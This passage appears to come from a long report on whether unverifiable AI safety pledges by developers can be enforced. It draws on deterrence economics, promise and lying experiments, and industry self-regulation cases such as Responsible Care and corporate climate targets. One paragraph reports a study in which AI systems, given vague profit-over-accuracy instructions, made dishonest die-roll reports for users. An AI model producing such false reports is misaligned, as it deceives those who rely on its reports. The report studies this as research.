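Legislators could also require insurance, so that someone can pay. This helps if the insurer can see how careful the company is and set the premium to match. If it can't, insurance may make the company less careful. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy and then spends less on inspections and training, because its own money is no longer at risk. Shavell (2005) repeats the warning in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* and adds that such requirements can shut out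 companies with few assets. An insurer of a frontier developer would have to check the same conduct that rivals can't, but it could make access to the company's records a condition of the policy.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that AI developers carry liability insurance and pay punitive damages (damages beyond compensation) for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a much larger one. A developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it still had the money. But some breaches may not cause a smaller accident first.

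### Small breaches and wrongful convictions

If every breach carries the largest fine a company can pay, a developer that has skipped one safety test faces no larger fine for skipping the rest, and it may also destroy the records. Economists call the incentive to stop at a lesser offence marginal deterrence, and modern work on it begins with Stigler (1974), *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970. Legislators can create this incentive with a scale of fines, setting a small fine for a test finished three days late, a far larger one for a forbidden training run, and an extra fine for concealment. But if a company can pay at most $20 billion and legislators reserve that fine for the worst breach, they have to set a smaller one for the second-worst.

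Regulators also make mistakes. If a company has a 1% chance of being fined when it keeps its pledge and a 5% chance when it breaks it, the breach raises the risk by only four percentage points. Deterring a breach that would gain the company $1 billion then takes a $25 billion fine, and a company that keeps its pledge bears an expected cost of $250 million. A stricter standard of proof might cut the two chances to 0.1% and 2.5%. The fine would have to rise to about $42 billion, but the honest company's expected cost would fall to about $42 million.

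Wrongful fines may matter more for voluntary pledges than for ordinary laws. A company can't opt out of a law against fraud, but it can avoid being wrongly fined for breaking a pledge by not making one, or by making it too vague to break. Very large fines might therefore lead companies to make fewer and vaguer pledges.

A mistaken conviction can destroy a company. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, a jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice. Judges unanimously overturned the conviction on appeal, as Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) note in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

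### Fines that courts and governments won't impose

US law may not allow penalties large enough to make up for low odds of detection. The Constitution forbids excessive fines, and the Supreme Court held in 1998 that a punitive forfeiture must not be grossly disproportionate to the offence. In 2003 it said that few awards of punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would survive. With the compensation added, a company at that limit pays ten times the harm, so its expected payment covers the harm only if the chance of paying is at least 10%. At a 5% chance, it would have to pay twenty times the harm. That ratio doesn't apply to government fines, and a prosecutor could argue that the gravity of a breach includes the disaster it risked. But a judge may find it hard to approve a $20 billion fine for a training run that hurt nobody.

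Officials may not even seek a severe penalty. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high, and that English courts seldom carried out the death penalties the law prescribed for lesser crimes. Governments may be just as reluctant to ruin a company whose products their economies and armed forces rely on. Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, told senators in 2013 that some banks had grown so large that it was difficult to prosecute them. Suppose a violation has a 5% chance of being proven, and officials would impose a $20 billion fine in only one proven case in 20. The expected penalty is then $50 million. If they imposed a $2 billion fine in every proven case, the expected penalty would be $100 million.

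One answer is to punish the owners and leave the company running. The law professor John Coffee suggested in 1981 that courts collect fines in newly issued shares, which reduces the value of existing shares. A company short of cash could pay such a fine and keep its engineers working. Share fines don't help when a government wants a national champion to stay ahead, because that government may want the company to break its commitment.

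### Penalties other than fines

Prison can deter a manager whose company could never pay the fine, and Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for companies with too few assets. The threat works only if prosecutors can show who made which decisions. Dyck and colleagues report that the defendants in their fraud cases all settled before a final verdict, because directors' and officers' insurance doesn't protect convicted executives. In a settlement, the company and its insurer pay, and the executives usually avoid prison.

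Personal fines are weaker, because a company can promise its managers higher pay for taking the risk. Legislators can forbid the company to reimburse the fines, but a generous bonus is hard to distinguish from a reimbursement.

Frontier developers in the United States don't need a licence to train a model, so a regulator can't punish them by taking one away. But governments can stop buying from a company. If its public contracts bring in $200 million of profit a year, a five-year exclusion would cost it $1 billion. At a 5% chance of discovery, that would deter a breach worth up to $50 million. The threat is weakest where the government has no other good supplier.

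### Catching more offenders or punishing them harder

Research on crime doesn't support Becker's formula, in which doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its size. Nagin's *Deterrence*, which updates his 2013 review, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), from the US Justice Department's research agency, calls certainty "vastly more powerful", but it summarises Nagin's review and is not separate evidence.

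Nagin relies on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In a randomised trial, people were much more likely to pay overdue fines when they faced an imminent threat of even a short time in jail. In California, arrests were about 20% lower among people who faced a very long sentence for a third serious conviction than among similar people who did not. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two studies of young people reaching the age at which adult courts take over found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes, although in one study they knew that jail had become more likely.

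Nagin infers from this that adding years to a long sentence does little, but that making a very light punishment heavier can matter. This doesn't support a $1 million cap on fines for a company with billions in revenue, because such a fine is at the light end of the scale, where an increase is most likely to have an effect.

It is unclear how much else applies to companies. A company can pay lawyers to estimate its liability, while a burglar may not consider whether a sentence is ten years or eleven. This suggests that companies should respond more to severity than street offenders do. But the executive who approves a breach may expect to leave before anyone fines the company. Some of the evidence on certainty also comes from police patrols, which deter people partly by being visible, and data centres have no equivalent.

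Nagin's explanation of why certainty of punishment deters people may apply to companies better than the crime statistics do. People who are arrested can lose friends, a job and their reputation whatever the sentence, so the chance of arrest matters more than the length of the punishment. Companies suffer similar losses when they are caught. Dyck and colleagues use an earlier estimate that exposing a fraud wipes out 25% of a company's equity value. For a company worth $100 billion, that is $25 billion, more than the $20 billion fine. But part of that loss corrects a share price that the fraud had inflated. Fraud also harms shareholders, whereas they might welcome a broken safety pledge if it let the company release a better model six months early.

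### How much fraud stays hidden

Dyck and colleagues used Arthur Andersen's collapse to estimate how many frauds go undetected. The firm's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to scrutinize the old accounts, as did journalists and short sellers. Other companies got less scrutiny. The researchers looked at 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other large US companies, and counted the frauds in each group that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

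Suppose fraud was uncovered at six in every 100 former Andersen clients and at two in every 100 other companies. If both groups were equally dishonest, and the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients exposed every fraud among them, then normal scrutiny catches only a third of frauds. The actual ratio of the rate at other companies to the rate at former Andersen clients was 0.29 for frauds that auditors helped to expose, 0.34 for serious corrections to accounts, 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases pursued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45.

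The first assumption held up fairly well. Former Andersen clients had looked no more dishonest than other companies from 1998 to 2000, and between 2004 and 2006 the difference in exposed fraud had largely disappeared. The second assumption is surely too strong, since some frauds must have escaped even the extra scrutiny. This makes 0.33 an upper bound, so at least two-thirds of frauds normally stay hidden. However, the figure of 0.29 comes from just 21 cases, and the securities frauds are allegations that no court confirmed, because the defendants settled.

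If breaches of AI pledges came to light a third of the time, a $3 billion fine would offset a $1 billion gain, and the 3% fine in the example would deter breaches worth up to $500 million. Large public companies have to publish audited accounts, and lawyers look for someone to sue whenever a share price drops sharply. But nobody similarly audits a developer's claim to have stopped a training run, so breaches of such a pledge are probably detected less than a third of the time, perhaps far less.

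### Rewards for confessing and informing

Authorities can learn more without inspecting anyone if they give insiders a reason to come forward. Antitrust agencies offer leniency to cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices. Only the first member to confess escapes punishment, so each has to worry that another will confess first.

In 1993 the US Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first cartel member to confess before an investigation had begun. According to the department, applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. In a 2009 study of two decades of US cartel cases, the economist Nathan Miller found that discoveries rose just after the change and then fell below their old level, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. But nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden, so his conclusion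 depends on his model of how cartels form and break up.

A developer that breaks its own pledge has no partner company that could report it, but a regulator could still offer leniency to the first executive who confesses or to a company that reports itself. A company facing a 5% chance of a $20 billion fine has an expected fine of $1 billion, so it would rather confess if the reduced fine were slightly less than that. Its expected punishment would barely change, and the regulator would learn of the breach. A company that put its chance of exposure at 1% would confess only if the fine were below $200 million, so leniency works badly for the best-hidden breaches.

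Bounties pay people to report wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that money significantly raised the chance that someone would speak up. Reputation was generally a weak motive, except for journalists covering large cases. If 20 people know of a breach and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 18%. If a bounty raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 64%. In practice, the chances aren't independent because colleagues influence one another, and a company can respond to a bounty by telling fewer people.

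Large fines can also pay for large bounties. The SEC gives informants between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. Under the same rule, a single $1 million fine for a broken AI pledge would earn an informant nothing, while a $1.5 billion fine would earn at least $150 million. That difference would matter to an engineer with several million dollars in company shares. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US senators introduced in May 2025, would have prohibited retaliation against employees who report AI dangers or violations, but it offered them no share of a fine.

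A bounty also requires something definite to report, and an informant would have little chance of proving that a company broke a pledge as vague as OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute.

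## Laboratory experiments on promises nobody can enforce

Fines and bounties work on a company that keeps its word only when doing so is profitable. But many people keep promises that they could profitably break, even when nobody would find out. Economists have measured how often people do this by giving strangers real money and a chance to cheat.

### A broken promise that looks like bad luck

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, designed a game that closely resembles an unverifiable pledge. They paired students in California anonymously as A and B. A first chooses whether to go in or stay out, and staying out gives each player $5. If A goes in, B decides whether to roll a die. If B doesn't roll, B gets $14 and A gets nothing. If B rolls, B gets $10 and A gets $12, unless the die shows a one, in which case A gets nothing. A never learns what B chose, so an A who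 gets nothing can't tell whether B chose not to roll or rolled a one.

If both players care only about money, B won't roll, and A will foresee this and stay out. A note from B beforehand doesn't change the payoffs, so A should ignore it if talk is empty. The experimenters let B send a note in some sessions, and in others they raised the payoff for staying out to $7, which made trusting B less attractive.

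| Share of Bs who rolled | No notes allowed | Notes allowed | B promised to roll | B could write but didn't promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out pays $5 | 44% | 67% | 75% | 56% |
| Staying out pays $7 | 25% | 49% | 83% | 16% |

The notes also made the A players more trusting. The share who went in rose from 56% to 74% when staying out paid $5, and from 23% to 47% when it paid $7.

The gap between Bs who promised and Bs who didn't exaggerates the effect of promising, because people who already plan to roll may be more willing to promise. Comparing whole sessions is fairer because participants didn't choose whether their session allowed notes. Across both payoffs, 57% of Bs rolled when they could write notes and 34% when they couldn't. If the notes had no effect on Bs who made no promise, promising raised a promiser's chance of rolling from about 36% to 79%. That difference measures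 how strongly the promise bound them, but it is a rough estimate because each group had fewer than 50 pairs.

When only A could write to B, the notes had no detectable effect, and 39% of Bs rolled. So B's own words seem to matter, and friendly contact alone doesn't explain the result. Fear of the experimenters doesn't seem to explain it either. Other researchers repeated the game with a double-blind procedure, which hides who chose what even from the experimenters, and got results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

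An A who receives $12 knows that B rolled, and an A who trusts a promise and gets nothing should think there is about a 61% chance that B broke it. A rival that hears nothing about a secret training run learns far less about whether an AI company kept its pledge.

The form of the promise matters too. In a later version of the game, B could only send a ready-made promise or decline to send it, and these promises had little effect. The text that seven companies signed at the White House looks more like a ready-made promise than a note in B's own words.

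### Keeping one's word and meeting expectations

Charness and Dufwenberg explained their results by guilt. In their model B feels worse about not rolling the more B thinks A was counting on it. Not rolling is worth

14 − 10γτ

to B, where τ (tau) is how likely B believes A thought it that B would roll, and γ (gamma) is B's sensitivity to guilt. Rolling is worth 10, so B rolls if 10γτ is more than 4. A person with γ = 0.5 rolls only if τ is above 0.8, and a promise can push τ past that point. Bs who rolled did believe that A expected more of them. With notes and a $5 outside payoff, their average guess at A's confidence was 73%, compared with 45% among Bs who didn't roll. But people who plan to roll may simply assume that others can predict it.

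In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated the two possible causes by switching partners. Pairs of German students exchanged short messages, and most promised to roll if they got to decide. A computer then picked a decider in each pair and gave half the deciders a new partner. Those deciders knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier chat. The new partners didn't know, so they had the same hopes as before.

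Deciders who had made a promise rolled 73% of the time when they still faced the person they had promised, but 54% of the time when they faced a stranger who had received someone else's promise. They thought the stranger's hopes were about as high. Whether the stranger had received a promise made no detectable difference to how often they rolled. People seemed to feel bound only by their own promises, and only towards the person they had promised.

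Expectations may still matter once someone has made a promise. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer later varied what promisers believed their partners expected, and promisers kept their word more often when they believed their partners expected more.

Of the experiments here, Vanberg's switched pairs also come closest to testing a promise that one person makes and another has to keep. A new chief executive inherits both the old pledge and the public's expectations, but in this experiment inherited expectations had no visible effect. The comparison is loose because the deciders had no connection to whoever had made the stranger's promise, whereas a successor works for the company that made the pledge and may feel bound by it, as some employees do.

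### Talk with and without punishment

Restraint in AI involves several developers, and many of the older experiments also studied groups. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) modeled a shared resource that anyone could overuse, such as a fishery. Each of eight participants divided some tokens between a safe investment and a common pool, which paid less per token as the group put more into it. The group would earn the most by putting 36 tokens into the pool, but if everyone followed their own interest, it would put in 64. Without an agreement, participants put in even more.

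The researchers compared groups that could only talk, groups that could only pay to fine one another, and groups that talked once and could then impose fines. Talk alone helped a great deal, even though participants saw only the group's total and couldn't tell who had cheated. Fines alone did little good after subtracting their cost to the participants. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines came close to the best possible result.

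Talking helps a group cooperate less when its members can take more from a shared resource. *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (2014) reports that groups that could talk reached nearly 100% of the best possible gain when members had few tokens, but only about 60% when they had many. In a similar game, Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, found that letting participants punish each other didn't raise cooperation, whether or not the group could also make informal agreements. The agreements worked better than the punishments. These results suggest that promises can increase cooperation without penalties, at least among people who have talked to each other.

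Communication raises cooperation much more when people talk face to face than when they send written messages. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of the effect and found an average of d = 1.01, or about one standard deviation. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average participant who could communicate cooperated more than about 84% of those who couldn't. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but 0.46 for written messages, which puts the average participant who could write messages above only about 68% of those who couldn't communicate. Developers mostly make their pledges in writing, so the smaller figure is the better guide. Even that figure may be too high for promises alone, because people who can communicate also explain the game to each other.

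### Lies that nobody can check

A developer may also have to report whether it kept its pledge, and outsiders may be unable to check the report. In *Lies in Disguise* (2013), Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi studied lying when nobody can check what people report. Students in Switzerland rolled a die in private and reported the number. A report of one to five earned that many francs, and a six earned nothing.

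Nobody could prove any single report false, but 35% of the students claimed a five, when only about 17% should have rolled one. Just 6% admitted to a six. Anyone who admitted to a six would presumably have reported any other number truthfully too. Since a sixth of honest people should roll a six, the researchers multiplied the 6% by six and estimated that about 39% of the students were fully honest. About a fifth lied as much as they could. More students than expected also claimed a four, perhaps because they wanted extra money without looking like liars.

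The researchers could measure dishonesty without identifying individual liars because they knew how often a die should show each number. Counting reassuring test reports can't reveal lies this way, because nobody knows how often an honest developer's tests should find a dangerous ability.

Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies of this type, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries, in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019). On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die paid $1 per spot, honest reports would average $3.50 and the most profitable lie would earn $6, so people who took a quarter of the difference would average about $4.10. The average doesn't show the split in the Swiss experiment between people who never lie and people who always take the maximum, so the honesty of a safety report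 could depend a good deal on which kind of person signs it.

### From one person to a company

Groups make most corporate decisions, and groups seem to keep their promises less often. Nielsen, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Teams Promise But Do Not Deliver*, repeated Charness and Dufwenberg's game with individuals and with teams of two, whose members chatted online and had to agree on what to do. Individuals clearly promised to roll 57% of the time and teams 56%, but individuals kept 60% of these promises and teams kept 27%. Teams that couldn't send messages rolled 21% of the time, so a team's promise had almost no binding force.

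The teams receiving messages still became more trusting, going in 53% of the time when the other side could write and 30% when it couldn't. A team that trusted a clear promise could expect to earn $2.70 on average, compared with $5 for staying out.

Loyalty, in the sense of wanting to earn more for a teammate, doesn't explain why teams broke promises. The researchers tested this explanation by letting one member decide alone while a silent partner received the same payoff. These deciders rolled more than 60% of the time, compared with 45% for individuals and about 25% for teams that decided together. They may have wanted to avoid looking selfish to the silent partner, who could usually work out their choice from the payoff.

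Teammates who could talk gave each other excuses. When one player asked whether not rolling made them a bad person, the other replied, "yeah but me too so whatever… worth the guilt". Some teams planned the deception. Of the teams that chose not to roll, 54% had made that choice before writing their first message, and 36% of those then promised to roll.

A management team deciding whether to honour a pledge is more like the chatting teams than like a student deciding alone. But unlike those teams of two anonymous students, who met for less than an hour, it leaves records that a court may read and may include a safety officer whose job is to object. The experiment also involved only 40 pairs of teams with messages, and not every experiment finds that groups behave worse than individuals. Nielsen and colleagues cite one trust game without messages in which teams of three returned as large a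 share of the money as individuals did. However, Martin Kocher and colleagues found in 2018 that people lied more about die rolls after chatting in groups of three, even when each person's pay depended only on their own report.

Sharing responsibility can also make selfish choices easier when nobody has promised anything. In a 2007 experiment, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang let people choose between taking $6 and leaving a stranger $1, or splitting $10 equally. About a quarter of those who decided alone took the $6. When two people decided, and the stranger got only $1 if both chose selfishly, about two-thirds did so. Each could tell themselves that the other might still prevent the unfair result. Breaking a training pledge would probably require several people to go along with it, and each could tell themselves that someone else might stop it.

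People can also have a machine lie for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues found that about 95% of participants were honest when they reported die rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they told an AI system how far to favour profit over accuracy and let it make the report. Those who delegated could profit from a lie without specifying it, much as an executive can set a release date and leave staff to decide which tests to skip.

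### Larger stakes

In the studies that Abeler and colleagues combined, larger stakes made little difference to how much people lied, but the largest were only about $50. Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy found in 2017 that the effect of stakes depends on whether people fear exposure. Higher pay didn't increase lying in the usual die game, but it did when participants only had to think of a number, so that nobody could ever catch them. This is a reason to worry about pledges that a developer could break in secret, since it may have billions of dollars to gain.

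The British television programme *Golden Balls* provides evidence from higher stakes. Two contestants talked, and then each secretly chose to split or steal a pot that averaged more than $20,000. If both chose to split, they shared it, and if only one chose to steal, that contestant took everything. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler found in 2012 that about half of contestants chose to split. The programme revealed both choices to millions of viewers, so these contestants had a reputation to lose.

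In *Malleable Lies* (2019), Uyanga Turmunkh and colleagues studied what contestants on a TV game show said before choosing whether to split a jackpot or try to steal it. Those who only hinted that they would split, or attached conditions, were less likely to do so than those who said it outright. Cheats seem to prefer statements they can later defend as true, so a vague pledge may be a warning sign.

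Even $20,000 is tiny compared with the value of a lead in AI, and the contestants were making promises on their own behalf. The experiments give good reason to expect many individuals to keep their own word when nobody can check, but much less reason to expect it of managers who discuss a pledge in private years after somebody else signed it.

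## Unverified company pledges in other industries

Many companies outside AI have also made public promises that nobody checked at the time. For some of these promises, researchers later found data on what the companies did.

Such research has to account for selection, because companies that sign a pledge differ from companies that don't. If mostly clean companies sign a pledge to pollute less, the pledge will look effective even if it changes nothing. If companies sign because they are in trouble, the same pledge may look harmful.

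### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. The main US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded at the end of the decade with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

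The codes required companies to take certain steps but set no level of performance. The pollution code required ongoing reductions in waste but didn't specify their size, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

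Members had also promised to make their safety and environmental policies public, a promise that outsiders could check by telephone. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that a campaign group called 192 facilities in 1992 and asked nine questions about these policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. In 1996 the association added reviews by industry peers. When the campaigners repeated their calls in 1998, only 25% of facilities were willing and able to give the information the programme required.

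Since 1987, the US government has required larger factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used these reports to follow 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. The factories wrote the reports themselves, but the law required the reports whether or not a company had joined Responsible Care.

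The companies that joined were larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same line of business. From 1990 on, they also improved more slowly. The difference was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies typically differed by 0.8 points. It stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, before and after it joined or left. This comparison keeps lasting differences between companies from affecting the result, but few companies joined or left in those years, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

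King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. The annual rate at which companies cut their toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully report large cuts that it would have made without any pledge. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry had improved mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

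These comparisons may leave out one benefit of the programme. King and Lenox suggest that it may have drawn critics' attention to companies that hadn't joined, which then cleaned up faster. If so, the pledge mostly changed the conduct of non-members.

### Correcting for who joined

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, addressed selection more directly by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. Pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana is better evidence of what membership does. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey doesn't also make it cheaper to clean up the Louisiana plant.

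After adjusting only for measurable differences, such as size and industry, members emitted about 20% more toxic air pollution per employee than non-members. After correcting for the kinds of companies that chose to join, the gap was 3% to 5%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the apparent harm therefore came from the kind of company that joined. The uncertainty ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so a large benefit was unlikely.

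Their final estimates, published in 2013 and based on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, were worse for the programme. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year. The estimated size of the effect evidently depends on the sample and method, but neither version found that the pledge reduced pollution on average.

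King and Lenox suggest why a pledge might make pollution worse. Membership protected a company accused of carelessness, because it could point to the programme and say that it followed accepted practice. If this eased the pressure from critics and regulators, the company had less reason to spend money on cleaning up than it would have had without the pledge.

### Fewer accidents, and then outside certification

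The same programme seems to have made plants safer. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. To correct for selection, they used pressure from pollution regulators, which might push a company to join but shouldn't by itself prevent accidents. That assumption is debatable, since a company in trouble over pollution may also tighten its safety procedures. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants, still worth about $180 million a year.

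Companies have their own reasons to prevent accidents. An explosion can destroy the plant and kill its workers, and the company can't hide it. Toxic emissions mostly harm people outside the company, and the company saves money by doing less about them. A pledge that comes with practical advice may therefore help managers prevent accidents, which they already want to do, even if it can't make them cut emissions.

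The safety benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

From 2005 the association required every member to have an independent auditor certify its management practices, and to renew the certificate every three years. Li and colleagues compared members with non-members before and after this change, using 1,460 facilities, and found no significant effect on accidents. The published version of their study, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, covered 1,136 facilities and reached the same result. They also cite early evidence from a related study that members reduced their polluting emissions more than non-members did once certification began. They explain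 the difference by arguing that outside checks help where companies have been neglecting a pledge and add little where companies already have good reason to keep it. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the early evidence about emissions.

### Climate targets that disappeared

A target to cut greenhouse gas emissions by a certain year is much easier to check than a promise of "ongoing reduction". In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) studied 1,041 companies whose targets fell due in 2020. The targets covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or at least 80% of the emissions from the energy it bought. The data came from CDP, which collects climate reports from companies.

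| Outcome of the 2020 target | Companies | Share | Issued a press release on the outcome | Got press coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

A target counts as disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it without meeting it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair, the Finnish national airline, had a 2020 target that was missing from its financial statements when that year arrived. By then Finnair had two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

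Some companies replaced an old target with a more ambitious one, so not every target that disappeared was missed. But among the disappeared targets for a company's total emissions, 63% would have been missed, according to the companies' own figures. If the same share applies to the other disappeared targets, about 290 of the 1,041 companies fell short, and only 88 of them reported it to CDP. The press covered three of the 290, or about 1%. Anyone who read the reports could have found many of the others, so the chance of detection can be very low even when a pledge leaves a public record.

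Companies that missed their targets saw no significant fall in share price or rise in environmental proposals from shareholders. Their media coverage didn't become more negative and their environmental ratings generally didn't fall, though both had improved when companies announced the targets. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the pandemic, unusually ambitious targets or earlier warnings of failure explained the lack of a penalty, and found that none did. The one exception was a rating agency that marked down companies that had missed easy targets.

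FedEx and Kraft Heinz were two of the three companies whose failure reached the press. From just before the news to ten days after it, their shares fell by about 4% and 6%, respectively, relative to what the researchers expected. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases are too few to establish that the headlines caused the losses. But all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports, so any penalty fell on companies that had disclosed it.

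Companies met their targets less often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure (57%) than elsewhere (71%), mostly because more targets disappeared. Companies under pressure may prefer to drop a target quietly, or companies elsewhere may claim success more freely, since CDP's data are self-reported.

The study is good evidence about reputation, but it can't measure how much targets bind companies because it compares companies that had targets only with one another. Those companies were already more valuable and had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP, the opposite of the pattern among companies that joined Responsible Care. Many of the 633 that met their targets might have cut their emissions just as much without them. Targets are also common despite the lack of penalties. Tonello (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of the large US companies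 in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target in 2025.

### The Business Roundtable's statement on corporate purpose

In August 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a statement on the purpose of a corporation. The 181 executives who signed it committed to serving customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita asked each company who had approved its decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that answered, 47 said their board had not approved it. Chief executives normally take a major change of direction to the board, so most of them probably didn't see signing as one.

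Bebchuk and Tallarita then read governance documents from the two years after the statement for US public companies that had signed it. Many had updated their governance guidelines but generally added nothing to improve the position of workers or other stakeholders, and most guidelines still put shareholders first. When shareholders asked companies to put the statement into practice, most replied that it didn't require them to change anything.

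Selection matters less here, because the researchers looked for changes within the same companies and found very few. It would distort the result only if the signatories would have moved further towards putting shareholders first without signing. A more serious objection is that a company can treat its workers better without rewriting its guidelines. Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal studied conduct and found that signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often than other companies in their industries. This finding describes the kind of companies that signed, but doesn't establish whether signing changed their conduct.

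Some companies said that they already lived up to the statement. If they were right, the pledge had no binding force.

### Programmes with more outside pressure

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in making accidents less likely. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which could then do its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition, so a utility that spent more on safety had less to fear from rivals.

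Outside audits seem to have helped with ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which certified facilities cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. The Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King's review of this research, lists impartial evaluation and pressure from campaigners or regulators among the features of programmes that work. The law also backs some pledges, such as the privacy promises that the US Federal Trade Commission enforces.

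Even with good data, researchers can disagree about whether a pledge changed what companies did. In 1991, under a programme known as 33/50, the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. Innes and Sam (2008) note that one study credited the programme with significant reductions, while another argued that the effect disappeared after allowing for changes over time.

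### Records that AI pledges don't leave

Researchers could judge Responsible Care because a law required factories to report their emissions every year. King and Lenox warned that in many industries "an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible". No comparable record exists of how much computing power each AI developer gives to safety research or how hard its staff tried to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. Published scores of AI companies don't provide this information because they mostly measure disclosure.

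A company reporting a climate target to CDP has to say which emissions the target covers and how much progress it has made. OpenAI never defined its pledge of 20% of compute that precisely.

The small number of frontier developers is another obstacle. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to join a programme at the same time, which leaves no other companies to compare them with. Most of the leading US developers signed the White House commitments within a few months of each other, so a study like theirs would be hard to do even with complete data.

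The difference between accidents and pollution suggests which AI pledges are more likely to be kept. A developer whose model weights are stolen suffers a loss itself, and it can learn defences from other companies, so a pledge to guard weights resembles a pledge to prevent explosions. A pledge to reserve computing power for safety research is more like a pledge to control pollution, since the company bears the cost and much of the benefit goes to other people. The comparison with accidents is imperfect, however, because a company can fail to notice a skilled theft, unlike an explosion.

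## Scientific moratoria without verification

Competing scientists have sometimes agreed to stop research they considered dangerous, even though nobody would inspect their laboratories. Biologists have tried some version of this at least four times since 1974. In three cases, no breach has come to light. In the fourth, a researcher in China implanted gene-edited human embryos, and several foreign colleagues knew months before the public did.

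### Recombinant DNA

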